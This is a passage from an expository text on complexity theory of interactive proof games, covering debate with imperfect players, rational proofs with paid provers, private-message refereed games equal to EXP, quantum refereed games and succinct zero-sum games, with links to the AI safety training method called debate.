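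For some other problems, typical inputs are about as hard as the worst ones. Suppose the task is to evaluate a quadratic polynomial g modulo 101, and a program gets it right at 95% of points but perhaps not at 7. Pick a random number b and ask the program for g at 7 + b, 7 + 2b and 7 + 3b. Each of these is a uniformly random point, so all three answers are right with probability at least 85%. The value at 7 then follows from the identity

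g(7) = 3g(7 + b) − 3g(7 + 2b) + g(7 + 3b).

The method extends to polynomials in many variables, and some of these polynomials encode PSPACE-complete or EXP-complete problems. If a fast program could evaluate such a polynomial correctly on almost all inputs, it would yield a fast randomised program for every input. A designer can therefore build a game in which play is hard on typical inputs if it is hard at all. The questions people want answered in practice may not have this structure, and most of them could be easy.

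A second limitation is that the judge rewards a player for beating its actual opponent, who may be weak. Suppose that in the debate about the number of primes below 1,048,576, the yes-player falsely claims that there are 82,026, one too many, and the no-player, who can't count primes, disputes a random half each time. For ten rounds the yes-player invents counts for the two halves, making sure only that they add up to the count in dispute. By then the disputed range has only 1,024 numbers, so the yes-player tests each one, learns the true counts, and from then on puts the whole error into one half. The no-player wins only if it picks the false half ten times in a row, so the false claim succeeds with a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024. The yes-player tests about a thousandth of the numbers it would have to test for a full count.

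If the no-player can also test up to 1,024 numbers, it can check the yes-player's count once the range reaches that size. Unless the invented count happens to be right, the no-player can then trace the error to a single number and win.

To restore its advantage, the yes-player has to start counting correctly earlier, say when 32,768 numbers remain. It can then move the error around for five rounds while the no-player still has to guess. The yes-player loses only if all five guesses are right, which happens once in 32 plays. The no-player can respond by counting larger ranges itself. Extra computation helps here as long as the opponent's computation makes it necessary, until one side plays optimally.

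Rewarding players for solving a problem does not make them able to solve it. The value of a game depends on all possible strategies, including those that no available player could find. Irving and colleagues' case for practical debate also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

### Good news, bad news or an analogy?

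It is unclear how useful a theorem about optimal play is if nobody can play optimally. AI safety researchers have disagreed about this, both for the training method called debate and for related methods that reach even larger complexity classes.

A pessimist can argue that no machine we can build will solve problems outside P. If a training method would solve PSPACE-complete problems at equilibrium, and P differs from PSPACE, no machine we build can reach that equilibrium. A safety argument about only the equilibrium then doesn't apply to any system the training will produce. On this view, a proof that the method would solve a larger class of problems at equilibrium is bad news, because it means the equilibrium is harder to reach.

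Ordinary computers solve problems outside P whenever the inputs are small enough, since P only describes how running time grows with input size. The premise that no machine will solve such problems is therefore false if taken literally. A more defensible version is that no machine will solve them on large inputs in reasonable time.

Another objection is to the theorem's use of a polynomial-time algorithm to stand in for a human judge. If P represents what humans can do, the premise becomes "no machine can solve problems that humans can't", which is much less plausible. The pessimist can reply that P is meant literally, and that a machine's advantage over a person may be only polynomial. But P describes human ability poorly. People can solve a logical puzzle with ten brackets by hand, though the general problem is NP-complete. Adding up a trillion numbers is in P, but it would take a person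 more than 31,000 years at one number per second.

P also contains problems for which nobody has yet written a fast program. Estimating the efficiency of a new wind turbine design may be one. A machine that found a fast method would solve a problem in P that its human judges couldn't solve. The pessimistic argument therefore shows only that training won't reach the equilibrium on every input, and training could still achieve a lot.

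Optimists compare theorems about optimal play to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which show that an algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data and model capacity. Nobody has either, but such a proof rules out failure even under ideal conditions. If a game's optimal strategies led to wrong verdicts, stronger players could make the judge's answers worse. The debate theorem rules out such strategies being optimal when the judge is suitably chosen, but it doesn't show how weaker players behave.

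On a third view, the theorem is an analogy whose value depends on whether real players might do what its proof describes. The debate proof meets this standard fairly well, because two people who disagree about a long calculation can narrow the dispute to one line and check it. Proofs in which the players reconstruct an abstract computer's run cell by cell are less persuasive, because nobody expects a trained system to answer questions that way.

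A guarantee at equilibrium doesn't automatically carry over to players who fall short of it, but the theorem requires less than a full equilibrium. For a given input, the guarantee holds if the player on the correct side plays optimally on that input, whatever its opponent does and however badly either of them plays on other inputs. Unless BPP equals PSPACE, polynomial-time players must fail on some inputs, though these may be inputs that nobody asks about. The judge has trouble telling which inputs they are, because when the yes-player wins, its claim may be true or the no-player may have missed the refutation, and the transcript is the same in either case.

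## Can payment make a single player do the work?

A judge with only one player has no opponent to expose false claims, but it can try to make the true answer the most profitable one. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) worked out how much a judge can learn this way. Their player has unlimited computing power and sends messages to a polynomial-time judge, which then pays the player between zero and a fixed maximum, called the prize. The player cares only about maximising its expected pay. The exchange is a rational proof if every strategy that maximises expected pay also gives the judge the right answer.

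Payment helps establish that a Sudoku puzzle has no solution, a claim with no known short certificate. The judge pays the whole prize for a correctly filled-in grid, half for the answer "no solution", and nothing for a faulty grid. If the puzzle has a solution, the player earns twice as much by sending it, so when the player answers "no solution", the judge can conclude that there is none without seeing a proof.

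This scheme works because one of the two answers has a certificate. To learn how many solutions a problem has, the judge needs a different way to pay.

### Paying for a probability

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability maximizes the expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report does.

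Many natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 70%, and its pay equals the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. If it reports 70%, its expected pay is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 100%, its expected pay is 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The quadratic rule, also called Brier's rule, corrects this. Scaled to a prize of 1, it pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. If the true probability is p, the expected pay is

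p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

An honest report, q = p, earns 1 − p + p². That is p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)² more than a false report q earns. The forecaster who exaggerates from 70% to 100% now loses 0.3² = 0.09.

### Counting with one random test

Azar and Micali apply the rule to counting. Take a formula with 20 variables that is true for 300,000 of the 1,048,576 possible assignments of values. The player reports a count, and the judge divides it by 1,048,576 to get q. The judge then picks one assignment at random, evaluates the formula on it, and pays by the quadratic rule, with "the formula is true" as the event. The true probability p is 300,000/1,048,576, or about 0.286, so only the report 300,000 maximises expected pay. (Azar and Micali's own formula pays between 0 and 2, which doubles every amount but leaves the loss the same fraction of the prize.)

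The judge evaluates the formula once and never checks the count. A player that tests every assignment evaluates the formula about a million times. But if the player's count is off by one, the player's expected loss is (1/1,048,576)², or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, of the prize. For a prize of a million dollars, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

A player that pays for its own computing would do better to estimate. If it tests 1,000 random assignments and reports the fraction that make the formula true, its expected loss is p(1 − p)/1,000, about 0.02% of the prize. Testing all the assignments costs about a thousand times as much and earns two more cents on a prize of 100 dollars.

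Even a player that has tested every assignment but one has little reason to test the last. If it guesses the last result and is wrong half the time, it loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the prize on average. The last test is worth making only if the prize exceeds the cost of 2.2 trillion evaluations, which is around two million times the cost of testing every assignment. Each additional variable multiplies the required prize by four.

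By the theorem, the true count is therefore the unique optimum, but the reward may not cover the cost of computing it. Azar and Micali assume that the player has unlimited computing power that costs nothing to use, so this problem does not arise in their model.

### What one player can reach

A judge that knows the count can answer many yes-or-no questions. It can tell whether the formula is true for at least half of all assignments. This problem is complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether at least half of all strings of a certain length pass a polynomial-time test. The judge can also tell whether the count is odd, though here a miscount of one always gives the wrong answer.

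The entire polynomial hierarchy also needs only one round, in which the player sends a single message and the judge then flips its coins and pays. This follows from Toda's theorem that a polynomial-time program can decide any problem in the hierarchy if it is given the answer to one counting problem. By contrast, public-move games gain only one level of the hierarchy with each extra move.

Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, proved that one round is also enough for any problem that a polynomial-time program can solve by putting a series of questions to a PP oracle, a black box that answers any question in PP in one step. They showed that one round decides exactly the problems in PP if the player's message is limited to logarithmically many bits. A single bit is enough for the majority question. The player says whether the formula is true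 for most assignments and wins the prize if that answer matches the formula's value on a random assignment. If p is the fraction of assignments that make the formula true, a wrong answer lowers the player's expected winnings by |2p − 1| of the prize. With 20 variables and no tie, this is at least about two millionths of the prize.

With more rounds, the judge can ask majority questions about other majority questions. The player first predicts which answer most cases have, the judge picks one case at random, and the player then answers that case. This tempts the player to lie about the case so that its answer matches its prediction.

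Azar and Micali remove this kind of temptation by scaling payments down until a player always loses more by lying than the lie could gain elsewhere. If a lie about the case costs the player at least two millionths of the prize, the payment for the prediction has to be smaller than that. A wrong prediction may then cost only about 4 × 10⁻¹² of the prize, and each further round makes the loss from a wrong answer smaller still.

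Problems built from a fixed number of nested majority questions form the counting hierarchy. PP is its first level, and at each later level the majority question can consult an oracle for the level below. Azar and Micali proved that one paid player with a constant number of rounds decides exactly the problems in this hierarchy. With k rounds, the player can decide every problem in the first k levels and none beyond level 2k + 1, so the exact power of a single round is still open. With polynomially many rounds, the player decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

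At that point payment adds nothing to ordinary interactive proofs. It matters most when the exchange is short.

### Demanding a larger margin

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, point out that a player may "get lazy" and return a default answer when the loss is small. They measure this risk with the utility gap, the smallest loss in expected pay from any strategy that gives the judge the wrong answer. Mistakes that leave the answer correct don't count. The prize has to stay fixed in such comparisons, because a loss of one cent on a one-dollar prize becomes a loss of one dollar on a hundred-dollar prize. (The papers write the gap as u when the loss exceeds 1/u, so a larger u gives a weaker guarantee.)

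With an interactive proof, the judge can keep a constant gap between the expected payments for right and wrong answers. The judge pays half the prize if the player answers "no". If the player answers "yes", the judge runs the proof and pays the whole prize if it accepts the proof. Suppose the judge always accepts true claims and accepts false ones with probability at most 1/3. A player that wrongly answers "no" loses half the prize, and one that wrongly answers "yes" loses at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of it on average. A single player can therefore be rewarded for deciding any problem in PSPACE, with a margin of a sixth of the prize, but the proof takes polynomially many rounds.

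In a single round, a larger margin restricts the solvable problems much more. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) studies a judge that uses only logarithmic memory and logarithmically many coin flips. If a wrong answer must lose a constant share of the prize, such a judge can decide exactly the problems that a polynomial-time program solves with a constant number of queries to an NP oracle, all made at once. If a loss of 1/n² is enough, the program can make on the order of n² queries, which is still enough for many optimisation problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network.

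The margins differ partly because the judges flip different numbers of coins. A judge that counts the ones in a 1,000-bit string can choose its random bit with about ten flips, and a miscount of one costs the player a millionth of the prize. Logarithmically many flips have only polynomially many possible outcomes, so the loss need not be exponentially small. Azar's thesis, *Super Efficient Rational Proofs* (2013), uses judges that run in logarithmic time. With these judges, a prize of polynomial size can make the penalty for lying large, whereas the method used for the 20-variable formula needs a prize that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

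Chen and colleagues also showed when payment is unnecessary. A judge can replace a payment of 0.79 by accepting with probability 0.79, and the result is an ordinary interactive proof if expected pay on yes-inputs differs noticeably from expected pay on no-inputs. The counting rule does not meet this condition. It pays an honest player 0.79 both for a formula that is true for 70% of assignments and for one that is true for 30%, although the answers to the majority question are opposite. The utility gap compares different reports about the same formula, so it can exist even when two formulas with opposite answers pay the same.

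### Several paid players

With two or more players, the judge can cross-check their answers and base payment on the result. In the model that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2015, the players form a team. They agree on a strategy beforehand, cannot communicate once questioning starts, and maximise their total pay.

Their simplest protocol covers NEXP and uses the half-prize scheme again. In the huge road map problem, the team gets half the prize for saying that no route visits every junction exactly once. If it says such a route exists, the judge questions the players separately, using a known method that lets an unpaid team prove anything in NEXP. A wrong answer again costs the team at least a sixth of the prize. Swapping yes and no extends the protocol to the opposite questions, such as whether every route fails. Unpaid teams cannot handle these questions in general if NEXP differs from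 its complement, as most theorists believe.

In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) gave each player its own payment. Suppose the judge wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The first player gets 1 dollar for saying no. If it says yes, it has to send a colouring, and the second player either approves it or names a link whose ends it claims have the same colour. If the second player approves, it gets 1 dollar and the first player gets 2. If it objects correctly, it gets 2 dollars and the first player gets nothing. If it objects wrongly, it gets nothing and the first player gets 2 dollars.

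The second player does best by approving a valid colouring and objecting to a faulty one. The first player can foresee this, so it sends a valid colouring if there is one and otherwise takes the dollar. The judge reads only two colours, even if the network has a million points. Unlike an opponent in a zero-sum game, the second player can earn money by approving the first player's colouring.

The two papers determine exactly what such players can decide at each size of margin.

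| Loss from a wrong answer | Players paid as a team | Players paid separately |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | polynomial time with constantly many NEXP questions | the same problems |
| 1 divided by a polynomial | polynomial time with NEXP questions, all asked at once | polynomial time with NEXP questions that may depend on earlier answers |
| Exponentially small | exponential time with NP questions, all asked at once | the same problems |

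To see where a polynomial margin comes from, suppose a program's answer depends on 50 NEXP questions. One player supplies all 50 answers. The judge runs the program with them, then picks one question at random and pays two other players to settle it. If the program's final result is wrong, at least one of the answers must be false. The judge finds a false answer with probability at least 1/50, so the first player loses at least a fiftieth of its pay on average.

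Paying players separately matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. A team may answer one question falsely if this leads to more profitable ones, whereas separately paid players can treat each question as its own game. With three yes-or-no questions, the judge can avoid the problem by asking all seven that might come up. With polynomially many, there are too many possible follow-ups for the judge to ask them all.

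The last row of the table is of little practical use. In one of the protocols behind it, the judge asks a player a random question, and the probability that this is the question the judge needs to check is exponentially small. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that protocols with exponentially small margins are not meaningful.

### Payment or an opponent?

A zero-sum game with values of 2/3 and 1/3 has a large reward margin. If the winner takes a prize, the player on the correct side can secure at least two thirds of it on average. A strategy that makes the judge wrong more often than right earns that player less than half the prize, so the player loses more than a sixth of the prize by using it. By contrast, in the counting example with a million-dollar prize, an outsider could change the reported count by one with a bribe of a cent. One advantage of the counting rule over a game is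 that the loss from a given error never depends on how well somebody else plays.

Paying one player is enough for the judge to decide any problem in PSPACE, and a single player has nobody to collude with. Beyond PSPACE, the judge needs at least two players, whether it pays them or sets them against each other. By definition, a zero-sum game requires only that the player on the correct side play well, and that player may care only about winning. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, that one player must be trusted to tell the truth, and count it as a limitation of these games.

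To pay for a count, the judge must also be able to draw a random case and evaluate it correctly. Suppose it misreads one result in 100 at random, in either direction. The most profitable report for the 20-variable formula is then about 304,486 instead of 300,000, because the payment rewards predicting the judge's readings, including its errors. The judge can correct for this if it knows its error rate. In the midpoint game from the discussion of public moves, a judge with the same random error rate would still name the right winner in 99% of plays against an honest player, even if it didn't know that rate.

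## How do private messages raise the power to exponential time?

The midpoint game settles disputes about programs with polynomial memory because the yes-player can write out the program's whole state halfway through its run. A program that runs for exponential time may also use exponential memory, and then its state is too long to send. The judge can still ask about parts of the state, but a player that knows which answers matter can tailor its lies to them. Private messages let the judge hide which answers matter.

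According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced private-message games, in which the judge questions each player separately. With polynomially many turns and the usual gap, these games decide exactly the problems in EXP, a result written as RG = EXP. Gutoski (2010) describes this as the competing-player analogue of IP = PSPACE in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*.

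### Hiding a question

Suppose a file contains the numbers 4, 7 and 9. Both players have read it, and the yes-player claims that the total is 21, one more than it is. The judge has time to look up only one number in the file. The judge asks the yes-player for all three numbers, which must add up to 21, and asks the no-player to report any one of them. If the two reports agree on that number, the judge accepts. If they differ, the judge looks it up, and whoever misreported it loses.

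The yes-player has to alter at least one number. If the no-player sees the yes-player's list, it reports an altered number and always wins. But if the yes-player knows which number the no-player will report, it alters a different one and always wins.

If neither knows, both have to randomise. A yes-player that always alters the 4 loses every time to a no-player that always reports the 4. The yes-player can win two thirds of the plays, whatever the no-player does, by altering each number with probability 1/3. The no-player can limit it to two thirds by picking a number at random. If the total really were 21, the yes-player could report every number correctly and always win. The game therefore has value 1 for a true claim and 2/3 for this false one.

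If the list has only three numbers, the judge should show it to the no-player. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers is too long to send, so the judge has to ask about parts of it. The best protection against tailored lies is then to hide from each player which of its answers the judge will compare with the other player's.

### Computing the value in exponential time

To show that private-message games decide only problems in EXP, we need an exponential-time program that computes their values. If a play involves at most L bits of messages and coin flips, there are at most 2ᴸ complete plays. L is polynomial in n, so the program can write out the whole tree of plays in exponential time.

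An exponential-time algorithm doesn't have time to list all the pure strategies. If the judge asks a player two 10-bit questions in turn and the player gives a one-bit reply to each, the number of pure strategies has more than 600,000 digits, although the tree of this player's questions and replies has only about four million complete plays. Zero-sum games are usually solved by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. With one variable for each pure strategy, the size of the linear program would be doubly exponential in n.

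Koller and Megiddo found a way to avoid this in 1992, and in 1994 Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel introduced a simpler one, the sequence form. It has one variable, or weight, for each sequence of replies a player might give to a particular series of questions. The weight is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses those replies, leaving out the probabilities of the judge's questions and the opponent's moves.

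In one example game, the yes-player either sends a written statement or agrees to answer a question. If it agrees, the judge flips a coin to choose question 1 or question 2, and the yes-player answers yes or no. The no-player sees none of this and sends one of two rebuttals, L or R. The judge accepts with the following probabilities.

| Yes-player's move | Against L | Against R |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 1/2 | 1 |
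| Yes to question 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No to question 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes to question 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No to question 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let b be the weight of the written statement and a the weight of agreeing to a question. Let y₁ and n₁ be the weights of agreeing and then replying yes or no to question 1, and y₂ and n₂ the same for question 2. The linear program is to maximise v subject to

v ≤ b/2 + y₁/2 + n₂/2

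v ≤ b + n₁/2 + y₂/2

a + b = 1

y₁ + n₁ = a

y₂ + n₂ = a

with no weight below zero. The first line gives the yes-player's chance of winning against L, and the second its chance against R. The judge's coin contributes the factor of 1/2 in front of the four reply weights. The replies to each question add up to a, because the yes-player must have a plan for either question whenever it agrees to answer one.

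The best solution is b = 2/3 and a = y₁ = n₂ = 1/3, which gives v = 2/3. No other solution is better, because adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 3v ≤ 2b + y₁ + n₂ + n₁/2 + y₂/2, and the right-hand side is at most 2b + 2a = 2. So the yes-player should send the statement two times out of three, and otherwise agree to a question and reply yes to question 1 or no to question 2. The probability of a reply is its weight divided by the weight of the sequence before it, so the probability of replying yes to question 1 is y₁/a = 1.

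The no-player moves only once here. If it moved several times, the program would need one extra variable for each situation the no-player can recognise. Each variable would represent the smallest payoff to which the no-player can hold its opponent from then on, and one inequality for each possible reply would keep the variable from being too large. The program has about as many variables and inequalities as the tree has positions. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, so the calculation takes time exponential in n.

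The method gives the exact value, so EXP is an upper bound for games with an exact threshold as well as for games with a gap. It requires players to remember all their own questions and replies. If a player could forget an earlier reply, several sequences might lead to the same situation, and the equations would not describe that player's strategies correctly.

### Reaching EXP by the narrowest of margins

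The other direction requires a game for each problem in EXP. The exact-threshold model came first. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied how the power of these games depends on what the players know and remember. According to Feigenbaum, they proved that private-message games with an exact threshold of 1/2 decide exactly the problems in EXP when both players have perfect memories.

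We can see why such games are so powerful by making the yes-player's probabilities encode a computation. Consider a circuit with exponentially many gates and a short program that computes how they are connected. Each gate takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 − ab, which is 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. Such gates are enough to build any circuit. The problem is to decide whether the last gate outputs 1.

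The yes-player sends the name of one gate or a special symbol, ∗. It should choose at random, with equal probabilities, among ∗ and all the gates that output 1. Write p(g) for the probability of naming gate g. If the yes-player follows this instruction, p(g) equals p(∗) when g outputs 1 and is zero when g outputs 0. For every gate g with inputs from gates h and k, the probabilities then satisfy

p(g) + p(h) ≥ p(∗), p(g) + p(k) ≥ p(∗), and p(g) + p(h) + p(k) ≤ 2p(∗).

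Other rules require that p(g) ≤ p(∗) for every gate, that the inputs to the circuit have the right values, and that p(g) ≥ p(∗) for the last gate. The no-player names one of the rules without seeing the yes-player's message. The judge rewrites that rule in the form "... ≥ 0" and finds the coefficient c of whatever the yes-player named. It accepts with probability 1/2 + c/4. On average, c is the amount by which the yes-player's probabilities satisfy or violate the rule.

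If the last gate outputs 1, the recommended probabilities satisfy every rule, and the judge accepts with probability at least 1/2. If the last gate outputs 0, no probabilities satisfy every rule. The rules force p(∗) to be positive, because otherwise every probability would be zero. They then fix the value of each gate in turn, starting from the inputs, and the rule for the last gate fails. The value of the game is therefore slightly below 1/2. The yes-player can still use the recommended probabilities, which break only the last rule, and only by p(∗). If 2¹⁰⁰ gates output 1, the yes-player still wins with probability greater than 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰², so no feasible number of plays could reveal that its claim is false.

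*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2003) describes the EXP-hardness of computing such exact values as already known. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor left open whether games with a constant gap could also reach EXP. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that they can, if the judge has polynomially many rounds.

### Fingerprints of an exponentially long state

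The proof builds on the algebra behind IP = PSPACE, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* points out. Kol and Raz combined Feige and Kilian's method with a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to settle disputes about a circuit's output. The game below uses their search but has a simpler last stage, because it can use more rounds.

Suppose the players disagree about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps and a memory of 2¹⁰⁰ bits. At each step, the computer replaces every bit with 1 − ab, where a and b are two bits of the previous state. Any exponential-time program can be rewritten in this form, with somewhat longer addresses and more steps. The judge knows the initial state, which contains the input followed by zeros. One bit of the final state gives the answer, which the yes-player says is 1 and the no-player says is 0.

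The players can't send a state, but they can send the value of a polynomial that encodes it. Consider a memory of four bits, with 1, 0, 1 and 1 at the addresses (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial

f(a, b) = 1 − b + ab

gives the right bit at each address and also has a value at every other point. With arithmetic modulo 101, f(3, 5) = 11. If the last bit were 0, the polynomial would be 1 − b, and its value at (3, 5) would be 97. The two polynomials agree only where ab = 0, which is true of 201 of the 10,201 possible points. Comparing one random bit would reveal the difference only a quarter of the time, but comparing the polynomials at one random point reveals it 98% of the time. For a memory of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, the polynomial has 100 variables, so a point consists of 100 numbers.

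To compare the players' accounts of the state after t steps, the judge prepares a different question for each of them.

1. It picks three random points, w₀, w₁ and w₂, and finds the quadratic curve Z with Z(0) = w₀, Z(1) = w₁ and Z(2) = w₂. It does all arithmetic modulo a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰.
2. It sends the curve to the yes-player and asks for the values of f along it. These form a polynomial U(r) = f(Z(r)) of degree at most 200, which the yes-player can send as 201 coefficients.
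3. It picks a random number s other than 0 and 1, sends the point Z(s) to the no-player and asks for the value of f there. The no-player replies with a number u.
4. It checks whether U(s) = u.

The yes-player doesn't know which point on the curve the no-player received. If it sends a false polynomial, that polynomial agrees with the true one for at most 200 values of s, so the check almost certainly fails when the no-player is honest. If the yes-player is honest, any false u fails the check. So if at least one player is honest and the replies agree, both replies are almost certainly true. If the replies disagree, at least one player has lied about this state.

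The judge doesn't yet know whose account is wrong, but it can search for a step where the two accounts diverge, much as in the midpoint game. The players can't disagree about the initial state, because the judge knows it, but they disagree about the final one. The judge compares their accounts of the state halfway through, then searches the second half if they agree and the first half if they disagree. After 100 rounds, it has found two successive states where the players agree about the earlier one and disagree about the later one.

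### Settling the last step

Let f encode the earlier state and g the later one. When the judge asked about the later state, the no-player received a point z and replied that g(z) = u. The judge must now decide whether this is true. Because each new bit is 1 − ab for two old bits,

g(z) = the sum over all addresses a and b of W(z, a, b)(1 − f(a)f(b)).

The polynomial W encodes the wiring. For an address z, W(z, a, b) is 1 when the new bit at z comes from the old bits at a and b, and 0 otherwise. The sum has 2²⁰⁰ terms.

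The judge asks the no-player to defend u with the sum-check protocol, which exposed the false count of a formula's solutions in the discussion of public moves. The protocol takes 200 rounds here, and the judge reveals one random number in each. At the end, the judge must evaluate a single term at a random pair of points. It needs the value of f at both points, and it can't ask for new values now because a player might lie about them.

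The judge avoids this by reusing w₀ and w₁, the two points it picked when comparing the earlier state. The yes-player has already supplied the values at those points, U(0) and U(1), and the players agreed about that state. The yes-player knows w₀ and w₁ but takes no part in the sum-check. The no-player has seen only one other point on the curve, Z(s), which contains no information about w₀ or w₁ because w₂ was also random. The numbers the judge reveals are therefore fresh random numbers to the no-player.

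If the no-player is honest, U is almost certainly the true polynomial because the players agreed on it, and the no-player passes the sum-check. If the yes-player is honest, U is true and u is false, so the no-player almost certainly fails. In both cases, the wrong player wins with probability less than 2 in 10²⁶. The players and the judge exchange less than a megabyte of messages in about 300 rounds.

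Evaluating W is the one step this account only sketches. The judge can do it quickly if the wiring is regular, for instance if each bit depends only on its neighbours. For less regular circuits, Kol and Raz have the judge ask the players for the value of W in another private-message game. That game can be short because working out the wiring, unlike running the computation, takes little memory.

The theorem implies that the judge can learn who would win even at checkers with no limit on the number of moves. The two players argue about a run of the exponential-time program that works out who has a winning strategy, rather than playing the game.

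The theorem also shows a difference between randomising and keeping secrets. An honest player in the construction never has to randomise, because every question has one true answer. Only the judge flips coins, and the coins would be useless if the players could see everything. A dishonest yes-player that knew s could add any multiple of r − s to the true polynomial without changing its value at s. The players would then seem to agree about a state that the yes-player had misreported, and the honest no-player would fail the sum-check because the judge would use false values of f.

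The judge therefore has to keep the two exchanges separate. The players' rivalry helps somewhat, since an honest no-player gains nothing by passing on its question.

### What a designer gains

The constant gap lets these games tolerate much larger mistakes than games with an exact threshold. In the game above, a player on the correct side whose strategy is 0.4 worse than the optimum still wins nearly 60% of the time, which is enough for the judge to find the right answer by repeated play. In the circuit game, which has an exact threshold, a mistake that lowers the player's payoff by one part in a trillion could make it impossible to tell yes from no.

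The gap also makes the value hard to estimate. The value is almost exactly 1 for yes-inputs and almost exactly 0 for no-inputs, so a program that estimated it to within 0.4 could tell them apart. For an EXP-complete problem, no deterministic polynomial-time program can do that on every input.

A similar argument shows that no deterministic polynomial-time player can answer every possible question honestly. Any exponential-time program Q can be extended so that, after Q finishes, it keeps Q's answer in one bit of memory for at least as long as Q ran, then rejects regardless of the answer. The no-player is then always on the correct side. The first question it is asked in the search is about a random point of the state halfway through the computation, and there is a tiny probability that this point is the address of the bit holding Q's answer. A player that answered every possible question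 honestly could therefore compute the answer of any exponential-time program, which is impossible in deterministic polynomial time.

This rules out honest play on every input, but a player might win just as often while answering such rare questions wrongly. The result also doesn't rule out randomised polynomial-time players, since BPP might equal EXP. But for deterministic players that follow the protocol, the hardness doesn't depend on any conjecture.

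The same technique can also help with ordinary computations. Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could send a large computation to two competing cloud companies and trust the result if at least one of them is reliable. An honest company needs time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The customer can do far less work if the circuit has a regular structure and the customer can evaluate, at one random point, the polynomial that encodes the input.

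Their protocol lets the customer reduce the total message length by using more rounds. For a circuit with d layers of gates, r rounds require messages of total length roughly d^(1/r) times a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. With a million layers, d^(1/r) is 1,000,000 for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three. Extra rounds help because each one lets the customer split the remaining layers into many intervals and narrow the search for the layer where the companies' accounts diverge.

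The same formula suggests why a game for EXP needs many rounds. If the circuit has exponentially many layers, a fixed number of rounds would still require exponentially long messages. One round is enough for exponentially large circuits with only polynomially many layers, and these circuits correspond to PSPACE.

### Quantum messages change nothing

The judge could not decide more problems if it and both players had quantum computers and exchanged quantum messages. Gutoski and Watrous (2008) proved in *Toward a General Theory of Quantum Games* that QRG, the class of problems that quantum refereed games decide, also equals EXP. QRG contains EXP because the judge can measure each message as it arrives, which turns it into an ordinary message.

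The upper bound is harder to prove because a quantum game has no finite tree. A player can choose from a continuous range of pure strategies and can keep part of a quantum system in memory while sending the rest to the judge. Gutoski and Watrous showed that a single matrix can represent a player's entire strategy over many turns. If the player receives and sends 50 quantum bits in total, the matrix has 2⁵⁰ rows.

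These matrices play much the same role as the weights in the sequence form, where the weights of the possible replies to a question must add up to the weight of the preceding sequence. In the quantum version, averaging out the last reply must leave a matrix for the strategy without its last turn, and this matrix must not depend on the question the player has yet to receive. These conditions are linear, like the equations for the weights. The matrices must also be positive semidefinite, which is the matrix equivalent of having no negative weights.

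When one player's choice is fixed, the probability that the judge accepts is linear in the other player's matrix. An exponential-time program can therefore compute the game's value by semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming to such matrices, even though quantum players may have strategies that ordinary players lack.

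## What remains if the game is short or the equilibrium only approximate?

The game that settled a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps took about 300 rounds. The simplest games have one turn, in which each player sends the judge a single message without seeing the other's, and the judge names the winner. Two AI systems play such a game when each submits one answer and a judge compares them.

If the messages have 100 bits, the table of results has 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. Nobody could write it out, but a circuit with a few thousand gates may be enough to compute any entry from its row and column. Fortnow and colleagues call a game specified by such a circuit a succinct zero-sum game.

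Computing the exact value of a succinct game is EXP-hard, as the one-turn circuit game with its exponentially small margin showed, but finding the value to within 0.1 is much easier.

### Short lists of messages

Suppose the yes-player picks one of 2¹⁰⁰ messages and wins unless the no-player names the same one. The yes-player's only optimal strategy is to pick uniformly at random from all of them, which wins with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But picking uniformly at random from any ten messages still wins at least 90% of the time.

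Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games*, proved that every one-turn game has nearly optimal strategies of this kind. Their lemma, which rests on the sampling argument given earlier, guarantees a list of k messages within ε of optimal play against an opponent with N possible messages if

k > ln N / (2ε²).

N is the number of messages the opponent can send, so it doesn't depend on the length of the player's own messages. A player that sends million-bit proofs against 100-bit rebuttals needs only 3,466 proofs to come within 0.1 of optimal play. But halving ε makes the list four times as long, and for an error of 2⁻¹⁰², about the margin in the circuit game, the formula gives 9 × 10⁶² messages.

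Lipton and Young also used the lemma to show that short, hard tests exist for circuits. One player chooses a circuit of size s to decide some language, and the other chooses an n-bit input on which the circuit might fail. If n is large enough and every correct circuit has size at least 27ns, there is a single list of 9s inputs on which each of the exponentially many circuits of size s gets at least a sixth wrong.

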